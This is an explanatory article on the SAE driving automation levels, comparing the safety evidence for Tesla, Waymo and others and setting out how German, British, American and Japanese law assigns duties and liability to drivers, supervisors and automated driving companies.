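Stopping can cause harm too. In February 2020 an EZ10 in Columbus, Ohio, braked abruptly at about 7 miles per hour and a passenger fell from her seat. NHTSA then suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles in the United States. Larger vehicles can also block a street by stopping in the wrong place. Texas introduced licensing and required emergency plans after robotaxis got in the way of first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

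### Tesla's rides without a supervisor

Tesla also runs a taxi service with no one supervising from inside the car. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) dates the first unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston to April. By early November the service had no safety staff in its cars in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) counts eight cities and includes California, which isn't on the list of places without staff.

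Some of the taxis are Cybercabs, which Tesla put into service in Austin on 3 September (Associated Press, *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026). They have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so passengers can't take control in an emergency. The taxi service had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026).

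News reports usually mention the service's absence of staff rather than its level. Under J3016, it would be Level 2 only if someone supervised each car remotely for the whole ride, which would contradict Tesla's description of the rides as unsupervised. It is Level 4 if the system always performs its own fallback, and Level 3 if the design sometimes relies on a remote person to do so. Level 4 seems more likely, but a passenger can't confirm it from inside the car.

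Federal regulators opened an investigation the day after the Cybercab's launch into whether the vehicle meets safety rules, according to CultureMap Austin's *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free taxis in Austin* (2026). That question is separate from the vehicle's SAE level, because a vehicle could fail those rules and still be Level 4.

Customers' Teslas are still Level 2. In October 2026, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in these cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Until then, an owner in Dallas has to watch the road while her car drives itself, even though Tesla runs taxis there in which nobody does.

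### What each role requires of the system

Level and ability aren't completely separate, because each level sets a minimum for what the system can do, though no maximum.

| Level | The least the system must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Steer or control the speed continuously |
| 2 | Do both at once |
| 3 | Do all the driving in its domain, refuse to operate outside it, recognise when it has failed or is about to leave, and alert the user in time |
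| 4 | Do all the driving in its domain and reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help |
| 5 | Do the same wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

A high level therefore indicates more about ability than a low one. A shuttle that its manufacturer has correctly classified as Level 4 can handle its own failures on its route, while a Level 2 feature can steer and control speed but may or may not be able to do much more.

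Even the Level 4 minimum has an exception for rare, catastrophic failures that disable the whole driving system, such as losing both main and backup power. A vehicle may have a separate way to stop where it is when this happens, but J3016 doesn't count that as part of the fallback.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is harder than it looks in the table. A Level 2 system doesn't have to detect its own bad driving, because the driver is supposed to catch it. At Level 3, nobody else is watching, so the system has to detect when it can't handle a situation. Koopman considers this one of the hardest problems in automated driving, because machine learning is poor at handling situations unlike its training data.

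In a driver's account from August 2026, a car running the latest version of Tesla's software failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). One report isn't enough to tell how often this happens. But a system that doesn't detect that something is wrong can't prompt the driver to take over, even if it drives perfectly for months before and after the mistake. A manufacturer can therefore have a good technical reason to keep a capable system at Level 2.

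### Choosing Level 2 to avoid regulation

A manufacturer can also have a bad reason to keep a very capable system at Level 2. Requiring the driver to watch the road can leave her responsible for the system and let the manufacturer avoid rules written for automated driving. In 2022, Koopman listed abusing Level 2 labels to evade regulation among the strategies to expect from the industry.

California has had this argument with Tesla. The state's testing rules apply to Levels 3 to 5 and require a permit, trained test drivers and a process for reporting collisions. In late 2020 Tesla gave selected owners a test version of its software for city streets, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked how it fitted the rules. The transparency website PlainSite published the correspondence in 2021.

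Tesla's lawyers replied that the feature was Level 2. They wrote that it couldn't recognise or respond to things such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, so the driver remained responsible for watching the road. This closely follows J3016's description of Level 2. The lawyers also expected the final release to be Level 2. Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was publicly predicting that Level 5 was close. In a March 2021 call, according to the department's notes, a Tesla engineer told officials that a tweet by Musk didn't match engineering reality.

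In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman argued that Tesla was testing a more automated system than its classification indicated, with customers acting as test drivers. J3016 supports part of their case because it classifies a prototype of a Level 4 feature as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Koopman later added that supervising a finished driver assistance feature is completely different from being an untrained test driver for an autonomous vehicle.

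In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering its position, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. But in August 2026 TechSpot still described the software as Level 2 and said its users in California were responsible for their cars.

Whether Widen and Koopman were right depends on what Tesla was building. The Level 2 label was wrong if the 2020 release was a prototype of a car that would drive without supervision, a reading that Musk's public statements support. The letters support the other reading, that the release was an early version of a product that would always need a driver, in which case the label was right.

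J3016 doesn't deal well with software that is both a supervised product today and a step towards an unsupervised one. Widen and Koopman's argument was strongest in 2021, when Tesla called the software a beta and gave it to selected owners. It is weaker now that more than a million people subscribe to a version whose instructions require drivers to supervise it, although Tesla's promise for next year shows that the company still aims to make the software unsupervised.

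The best reply to the objection is that owners can rely on the label to know who must watch. If California had reclassified their cars as Level 4 to regulate Tesla, an owner could reasonably have concluded that she was allowed to sleep, even though the software would have been no better at railway crossings. A state that considers supervised city driving dangerous can require the same permits and crash reports for it as for automated driving.

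This reply defends the label, not the manufacturer. "Level 2" leaves out how often drivers have to correct the system, whether the car's camera catches drivers who look away, and why the manufacturer chose to require supervision. It also doesn't make crash information public. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data showed that its driver assistance was on, but the published filing had details redacted. Anyone who knew the level could work out that the driver was supposed to be supervising, but not what the software did or whether a driver could have corrected it in time.

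### What to ask for besides the level

Anyone judging a system also needs to know its domain in enough detail to check whether a particular trip is inside it. "City driving" isn't enough, because it leaves out speed, weather, time of day and types of junction. They also need to know whether the system enforces these limits. J3016 requires Level 3 and 4 features to prevent their own use outside the domain but leaves this optional at Level 2, so a driver may be able to switch on a motorway feature in a street full of pedestrians.

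Performance figures should then cover the same domain. Tesla's reported reduction in major collisions in North America ranges from 68.8% on arterial roads to 40.3% on local streets, according to the electric vehicle news site EVWire. The first figure would mislead someone who mostly drives on local streets. An average over all roads could also improve just because people used the software more on the roads where it does best.

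Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the fine print undermines Tesla's headline safety claims. One problem is that Tesla compares its cars with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. A fairer test would compare similar cars on similar roads.

A test may also involve too little driving to reveal the problem. Tesla's *Article 39*, which summarises its evidence for approval in Europe, reports 793,000 test miles in eight countries without a collision caused by the software's performance. At the North American rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, that distance would produce an average of only 0.15 major collisions. Even a system with five times that rate would have a nearly 50% chance of covering the distance without one. The absence of minor collisions is better evidence, since they are more common.

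Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of situations such as roundabouts and crosswalks, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. That rate allows up to 2,300 failures, so a buyer would want to know what they were and whether a supervising driver had to step in.

A city considering a shuttle should instead ask how often it stops unnecessarily, how often staff have to come out and move it, and how many days a year the weather keeps it in the depot. A crash record alone is not enough, because a shuttle that hardly ever leaves the depot could have a perfect one.

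## Why the numbers are neither a safety ranking nor a roadmap

SAE International describes its driving levels, numbered 0 to 5, as nominal rather than ordinal, and says they imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment. Nominal numbers only tell things apart, like the numbers on football shirts, whereas ordinal numbers put things in order, like places in a race.

Many people rank the levels anyway, partly because the numbers are consecutive and the names run from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full". SAE has also been inconsistent. In *Automated Driving*, a two-page summary of the 2014 edition, SAE International wrote that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction, but it also advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels". The 2021 edition still contains the phrase "step-wise progression", in a list of the changes SAE made to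 the German levels it had adopted.

### The order the levels do have

Calling the levels "nominal" is too strong, because each step up to Level 4 gives the system a larger share of the driving. Nominal numbers, like those on football shirts, can be swapped without losing information, but swapping the labels 2 and 4 would hide this pattern. It is more accurate to say that the levels are ordered only by how much of the driving designers give to the system. PAVE's *Safe Autonomy*, a proposal for simpler categories from a public education campaign, takes roughly this view. Higher numbers mean more control authority for the technology, but not a linear progression or necessarily more safety.

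The steps between levels also differ in size. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 lets the driver stop watching the road, while moving from Level 4 to Level 5 doesn't change her role during the ride.

Giving the system a larger share of the driving doesn't by itself make a car safer, because safety in a supervised car depends on the system and the driver together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 in 100 of them, while a Level 4 system makes one every 500,000 miles with nobody supervising to catch it. The Level 4 system makes mistakes 50 times less often, but the Level 2 car is twice as safe, with one uncaught mistake every million miles. If the driver catches only 90 in 100, the levels stay the same, but the Level 2 car now has an uncaught mistake every 100,000 miles and the Level 4 car is five times safer.

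### Does adding a Level 2 feature prevent crashes?

If the levels ranked safety, a car with a Level 2 feature should crash less often than the same model without one. This is plausible because drivers using adaptive cruise control keep longer following distances and change lanes less often, according to CleanTechnica (2024). Lane centring could also, in theory, stop a car from drifting out of its lane before a lane-keeping system had to intervene.

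In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that studies insurance claims, looked for such a benefit in Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. Those with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, according to CleanTechnica. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's Level 2 feature ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction.

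*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used crash rates instead of insurance claims to study the same Rogues and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017. According to IIHS (2024), partial automation did not reduce rear-end or lane-departure crashes beyond what emergency braking and lane departure prevention already achieved. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats (IIHS, 2024).

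These are fairly old cars with simple motorway features, so the results are weak evidence about software that can drive across a city. As in the PARTS studies, drivers may also have seldom used the features. But the results count against the idea that a higher level means a safer car. Emergency braking, which has no level, prevents many crashes, while the Level 2 features in these studies had no measurable effect. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a later HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. It found that bundles of features such as emergency braking, lane departure prevention and high-beam assist reduced claims further as Mazda added and updated them. The largest reduction was 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026).

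### How safe is Level 4?

The evidence for Level 4 is much more encouraging, but almost all of it comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

Waymo has to report minor scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. To make the crashes comparable, the researchers read the description of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, which must have been about 4 per million. Compared with human-driven cars, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less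 often.

Waymo's own researchers found similar results in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The reduction at intersections was 96%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In September 2026, Waymo put the reduction in injury-causing crashes at 82%, based on more than 270 million miles.

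An insurance study comes closest to comparing Waymo with cars that have lower-level features. It covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and used two human benchmarks, all drivers and drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results:

| Compared with | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in bodily injury claims |
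| --- | --- | --- |
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The gap was only slightly smaller in the comparison with newer cars. However, this second benchmark is based on the equipment the cars had, so it isn't a crash rate for driving at Level 2.

Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crash much less than human drivers where the taxis operate, but weaker evidence about Level 4 in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared two Level 4 services in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less without a driver, so the exact rates are uncertain, but being at the same level didn't guarantee the same safety.

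Even Waymo's advantage varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though Waymo hadn't driven much there. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

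Injury figures need particular care because driverless cars are often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all the companies that file them and found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the difference. The 44% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to ride in one, although a crash that injures nobody because the car was empty is still a better outcome.

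### Why US crash reports can't rank the levels

NHTSA collects crash reports for both Level 2 features and automated driving systems. It is tempting to compare the totals. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency expects about 3,700 initial reports a year for Level 2 and 5,400 for automated driving systems, even though millions of cars have Level 2 features and robotaxis are still rare. The rules for reporting explain much of this:

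| | Level 2 | Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes that companies must report | Those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, plus those after which a vehicle is towed and many that only damage property |
| How the company finds out | Sometimes only if the owner gets in touch | Usually from detailed data recorded by the vehicle |
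| Miles driven | Companies don't have to report them | Companies don't have to report them |

A carmaker whose cars send back a lot of data may report more Level 2 crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from either total. NHTSA says it collects the reports to find defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

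Some of the criteria also mean different things for different vehicles. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. Damage can't explain the difference, since the automated vehicle was usually stationary when another vehicle hit it. Companies tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it away.

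The reports also can't show whether Level 3 is safer than Level 2. They group Levels 3 to 5 together, as IIHS (2026) complained to NHTSA, and Level 3 cars are very rare, so there is no good crash rate for Level 3.

### What companies did instead of climbing the levels

Waymo pursued Level 4 without first perfecting Level 2 and moving on to Level 3, the order companies would follow if the levels were a roadmap. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and some of its engineers first wanted a car that would drive itself on motorways and leave some of the driving to a person. Brad Templeton, who worked on the project, was among those who argued instead for a taxi that would need no driver but would stay within a limited part of a city. He describes the change of plan in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE’s “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018).

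Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, without first selling a feature that needed a person to supervise or take over. By July 2026 anyone could hail its taxis in more than ten cities. According to Templeton, Waymo was among those who thought Level 3 should never be built, because handing control to a person at speed is so risky.

Earlier automated vehicles hadn't appeared in the order of the levels either. In Templeton's account, driverless prototypes completed the US military's Grand Challenge in 2005, and the first automated vehicle in commercial use was a slow shuttle with no controls for a driver. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, came later and used entirely different technology.

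Mercedes-Benz has moved down the levels as well as up. Its Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 feature in the United States, went on sale there in late 2023. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had withdrawn it, at least temporarily, by January 2026. WardsAuto reports that American buyers of the updated S-Class get an advanced Level 2 system instead, and that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. The new S-Class is also designed to support robotaxis, according to Nvidia's announcement (Soares, *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*).

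BMW is also dropping its Level 3 feature from the 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. S&P Global (2026) gives mainly commercial reasons. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that worked only in limited conditions and regularly switched itself off. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed.

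Level 3 may still succeed. The features' low speed limits were part of the problem, and one that works at 81 miles per hour would be useful on far more journeys. But companies can evidently sell or drop Level 3 as a product, and don't need to master it before attempting Level 4.

Tesla is the best example of a company working its way up the levels, having gone from supervised software to unsupervised taxis. In 2018 Templeton doubted that driver assistance would evolve into driverless cars, and named Tesla as the most prominent company that disagreed. Tesla's taxis are evidence against him, though how strong that evidence is depends on how well they perform without help. But Tesla never sold a Level 3 feature, so if its taxis are Level 4, as seems likely, it skipped a level.

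### Do the numbers mislead whatever the text says?

Templeton thinks numbering the levels suggested that companies would build them in sequence and that driver assistance was an early form of driverless technology. He says many carmakers liked this idea because they were already good at driver assistance, and it implied they were on the right path. SAE later added a statement that the numbers aren't an order, partly at his urging, he says, but he considers this "not enough".

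He worries that Tesla drivers may pay less attention if they believe they have "almost a robocar", and that people who hear about Autopilot crashes may conclude that driverless taxis are unsafe. He also suggests that the levels played a small part in fatal Tesla crashes. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence that any of those drivers had heard of the levels, and he accepts that carmakers' publicity deserves much of the blame.

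Templeton also objects to defining a car by the human's role, which he compares to defining an early car by what the horse did. But his alternative depends on roles too. He would separate driver assistance, where a person is always alert, from "robocars", which he would divide by where they can drive. This removes the numbers and most of Level 3 but still classifies cars by whether anyone has to watch the road.

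Stayton and Stilgoe, social researchers who interviewed developers of automated vehicles, argue in Technology and Society that the scale encourages everyone to see more automation as progress. A low-speed shuttle at Heathrow Airport and a Waymo minivan in Arizona are both Level 4, though they have little in common, and Level 5 looks like the natural goal even though it may be unattainable. They think this draws attention towards better sensors and more computing power, and away from roads, maps and who benefits.

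Their strongest point is that an authoritative scale also shapes how people talk about a technology, so its authors are partly responsible for predictable misreadings. This misreading was predictable, because the US Defense Science Board had warned in a 2012 report, two years before J3016, that people wrongly took such levels for steps of increasing difficulty. Few car buyers will see a note on page 36 of a technical standard.

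There is less evidence that the numbers themselves cause confusion. Stayton and Stilgoe cite a survey suggesting that consumers don't know whether they can already buy a "self-driving" vehicle, and Cicchino notes that consumers sometimes take partial automation for a safety feature. Both kinds of confusion could come from advertising or from product names such as Autopilot. A better test would be to describe the same features to two groups, with numbers for one and only names for the other, and ask each group who has to watch the road.

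SAE's main argument for the numbers is continuity. German researchers and NHTSA had already published their own levels when SAE wrote its first edition, and SAE chose to change only what was necessary. Engineers, regulators and companies now share the shorthand that SAE set out to provide, and replacing it would create new confusion. Removing the numbers might not help much, since the names "partial", "high" and "full" also suggest a ranking.

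This is a good reason to keep the existing numbers, but not to number a new scale. Names that describe the person's duty, such as "driver supervises" or "user takes over when asked", would keep the distinctions that matter and give readers less reason to assume that the last level is best.

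## How statutes attach duties to the roles

SAE International's levels are "technical rather than legal", so a legislature has to create any duties that go with them. It must first decide who counts as the driver while a system is driving. In Germany, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. In Britain, that person will have a legal role other than driver, and in Florida the system itself is the operator.

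SAE also avoids the word "control" when it describes roles, because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it. In many American states, a drunk person asleep in a parked car can legally be in "actual physical control" of it, although she isn't controlling it in the engineering sense. Anyone applying J3016's roles to a statute therefore has to check how the statute defines each one.

### Germany: a driver who may look away

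Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 features. Under section 1a, a person who switches on such a feature and uses it to drive is still the driver, even though she isn't steering. Section 1b, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces in Haufe's *§§ 1*, lets her turn away from the traffic and the controls. In return, she must stay ready to perceive what she needs to perceive, so that she can take over at any time. She must do so without delay in two situations:

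- when the system asks her to;
- when she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the feature as intended no longer hold.

This is close to J3016's fallback-ready user, but the second duty is broader. Under J3016, the user is responsible for noticing evident failures in the vehicle, and the system for detecting that it is about to leave its operational design domain. German law also requires the driver to act if the feature is obviously outside its intended use, such as when a motorway feature stays on after the car turns onto a country road.

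The Act doesn't specify how many seconds the driver has to respond. The system must give her "sufficient" time, and she must respond "without delay". Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016) that the draft law defined neither a timely request nor intended use. A document from the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) explains that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge in each case. In practice, the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 partly fill this gap, but they bind the system, not the driver.

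*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes who pays after a crash. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even if he did nothing wrong. The only exception is force majeure, which generally doesn't include a technical fault. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she took proper care. The victim can claim directly from the insurer, so he doesn't have to find out whether the person or the system was at fault.

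The driver's role therefore matters less to the victim than to the driver, who may face a claim or a prosecution, and to the insurer, which may try to recover its money from the manufacturer. The car has to record when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. Even so, insurers often fail to recover anything, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. A new EU directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, explicitly classes software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

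Until this year the Act called these features "highly or fully automated", although the phrase covered only Level 3 and SAE uses "full" for Level 5. The government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026) replaced the phrase with "automated" and did not change the driver's duties. The amendment took effect on 1 July, according to Denner's *Points trading banned* (2026).

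### Germany: the technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act, for vehicles that need no driver. They cover a vehicle that "can perform the driving task independently within a defined operating area" (Library of Congress translation, 2021). An authority must approve each area.

These vehicles have a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a lorry is unloading in a narrow street, and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line, which would break a traffic rule. The vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, sends the supervisor data about the scene and proposes a way around. If she chooses a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out. It must also stop by itself if it loses the radio connection to her.

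The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. In J3016's terms, she is closer to a remote assistant than to a remote driver, and Germany made separate rules for remote drivers in 2025. Her liability is also lighter than a driver's. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, she is not presumed to be at fault, so a victim has to prove that she neglected her duties. The keeper is still liable even without fault, and must also maintain the vehicle and check it every day before it sets off, which is easier for a bus company than for a family.

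This role is well designed, because a supervisor's slowness alone never makes the vehicle unsafe. But the role has had little testing in ordinary service. In April 2026 the German vehicle authority said that no vehicle in the country yet had an operating permit corresponding to Level 4, though companies were running trials under separate permits.

### Britain: the user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the SAE levels. Its test is whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously", meaning that equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 feature fails this test however well it drives. The vehicle must also be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The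 Act thus combines a role with a minimum capability, whereas J3016 doesn't specify how well the system must drive.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. This is normally the manufacturer or software developer. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it hides safety information.

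If the feature needs someone in the vehicle, that person is the user-in-charge. She is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it. While the feature is on, she is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, so she commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and she must be fit to drive.

Her immunity can end with a transition demand, the Act's term for a request to intervene. The demand starts a transition period, during which the vehicle keeps driving and she stays immune. When the period ends, she has a driver's legal responsibilities again, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. If she does nothing, the vehicle must still deal safely with the situation.

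On journeys with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi trips, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with breakdowns and other problems. The operator can be the same company as the authorised self-driving entity.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

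Most of this is not yet operating. In 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in Britain is yet a user-in-charge, so a driver who relies on the immunity and looks away from the road has no protection.

### The United States: three answers to one question

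American states write their own traffic laws, and they disagree about who operates a vehicle while an automated driving system is on:

- **Florida:** the system is the operator, whether or not a person is in the vehicle.
- **Texas:** under a law passed in 2017, the owner of the system is the operator for the purpose of traffic law.
- **California:** the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage.

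Suppose an empty robotaxi runs a red light. Under Florida's rule, no passenger is to blame, but a computer can't pay a fine or lose its livelihood, so other rules have to hold a company responsible. Texas's rule does this directly for the robotaxi company. It works less well for a privately owned car, whose buyer may own the system but have no influence over how it drives. In California, the operator could be an employee who sent out the car that morning. Since July 2026, California's police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead.

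The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, proposed a better solution in its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act of 2019. A company volunteers to be the "automated driving provider" for a set of vehicles and must show that it is qualified, for example by having helped develop the system. The company is then the legal driver whenever the system performs the entire driving task. A vehicle without a provider can't lawfully drive itself. Because the company must accept the role in advance, nobody has to work out afterwards who was driving if something goes wrong.

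These rules mainly determine who has broken traffic law. After a crash, victims still rely largely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### Japan, China and the UN

Japan has allowed Level 3 driving since April 2020. Its Road Traffic Act counts using an automated driving device as driving, so the person in the seat is still the driver, as in Germany. The driver may look at a phone only while the device is within its operating conditions and only if she can take over immediately when it leaves them.

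Since April 2023 Japan has also allowed driverless services with a permit from the local public safety commission. The company running the service must appoint a supervisor, who monitors it from inside the vehicle or from a control room and has to respond after an accident. In civil law, whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit must compensate people it injures, unless they prove that they and the driver were careful, that someone else was at fault and that the vehicle had no defect.

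China has focused on regulating the vehicle. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems that takes effect in July 2027. It will require manufacturers to equip Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. This duty supports the driver's own duty to take over, but it doesn't settle who is liable if the driver fails to do so.

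UN Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, which isn't yet in force, also governs whether a vehicle can be approved. National law determines who commits an offence and who must compensate a victim.

The table compares the main roles. The British entries describe the law as it will be once it is fully in force.

| Law | Role | Duty | When it begins and ends | Who is liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
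| Germany, Level 3 | Driver | Stay ready to perceive; take over without delay | Readiness while the feature is on; taking over from the request or an obvious need | Keeper, without fault; driver, unless she shows she was careful |
| Germany, Level 4 | Technical supervisor | Assess manoeuvres; switch the vehicle off if necessary | While the vehicle is operating | Keeper, without fault; supervisor, if she was negligent |
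| Britain, person in charge | User-in-charge | Be fit to drive; take over by the end of the transition period | From engagement until she takes control; immunity ends with the transition period at the latest | Insurer pays first, then may claim from others |
| Britain, nobody in charge | Licensed operator | Oversee the vehicle and deal with problems | Throughout the journey | Insurer pays first; regulator can penalise the operator |
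| Florida | The system | Obey traffic law | While the system is on | Depends on negligence and product liability law |
| US uniform act | Automated driving provider | Obey traffic law as the driver | From the start of automated driving until a person ends it | Provider for traffic offences; other law for damages |
| Japan, Level 3 | Driver | Be able to take over immediately | While the device is on | Whoever runs the vehicle, unless they disprove fault and defects |
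| Japan, Level 4 | Supervisor | Monitor the service; respond to accidents | While the service is running | Same as for Level 3 |

### One crash under two laws

A woman is watching a film on her phone while a Level 3 feature drives her own car in a motorway jam. The jam clears and the system prompts her to take over, but she ignores it. Ten seconds after the prompt, the car, travelling at 60 km/h, starts to brake. Four seconds later it has stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. Twenty seconds after the prompt, a van runs into the back of it, and both drivers are injured.

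**In Germany**, she was the driver the whole time. Her duty to take over began with the request, and according to the car's records she did nothing for 20 seconds, so she would find it very hard to prove that she had been careful. Her insurer therefore has to compensate the van driver, but probably not in full, because he hit a stationary car with its hazard lights on. The van's keeper is also liable without fault, so a court would divide the loss by how much each side contributed. She can claim for her own injuries from the van's side, with a deduction for her share. She can't claim under the strict liability of her own car's keeper, because it doesn't protect the person operating the car.

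**In Britain**, suppose the 2024 Act is fully in force and the transition period is 10 seconds. She was immune for those 10 seconds, but by the time of the crash she had a driver's responsibilities again, so the police could consider a charge such as careless driving. Under the 2018 Act, her insurer has to pay the van driver if her car caused the accident while driving itself. A court might have to decide whether a car that has stopped because nobody took over is still "driving itself", and whether it caused the accident. If both are true, she can also claim from her insurer for her own injuries, less a deduction for her own fault.

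The victim gets paid in either country, probably by the same kind of insurer. The countries differ more if the van hits the car after 8 seconds, while the system is still driving. A British prosecutor couldn't charge her for the way the car was driving. A German court would ask whether 8 seconds was a culpable delay. She could reply that the system was built to give her 10 seconds, which is a decent argument, but the court might answer that she was watching a film and had no intention of responding.

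In both countries the manufacturer can be liable if the alert was too faint or the car could have reached the shoulder, because the woman's failure doesn't excuse a defective design.

### Two supervisors in court

Courts have decided few cases about fallback-ready users, because few cars have had Level 3 features. Cases about people who were supposed to supervise are more informative.

In 2018, a prototype Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Its system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to deal with whatever the system missed.

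Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She denied watching a television programme streaming on her phone, and her lawyers said she had been checking work messages on another device. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

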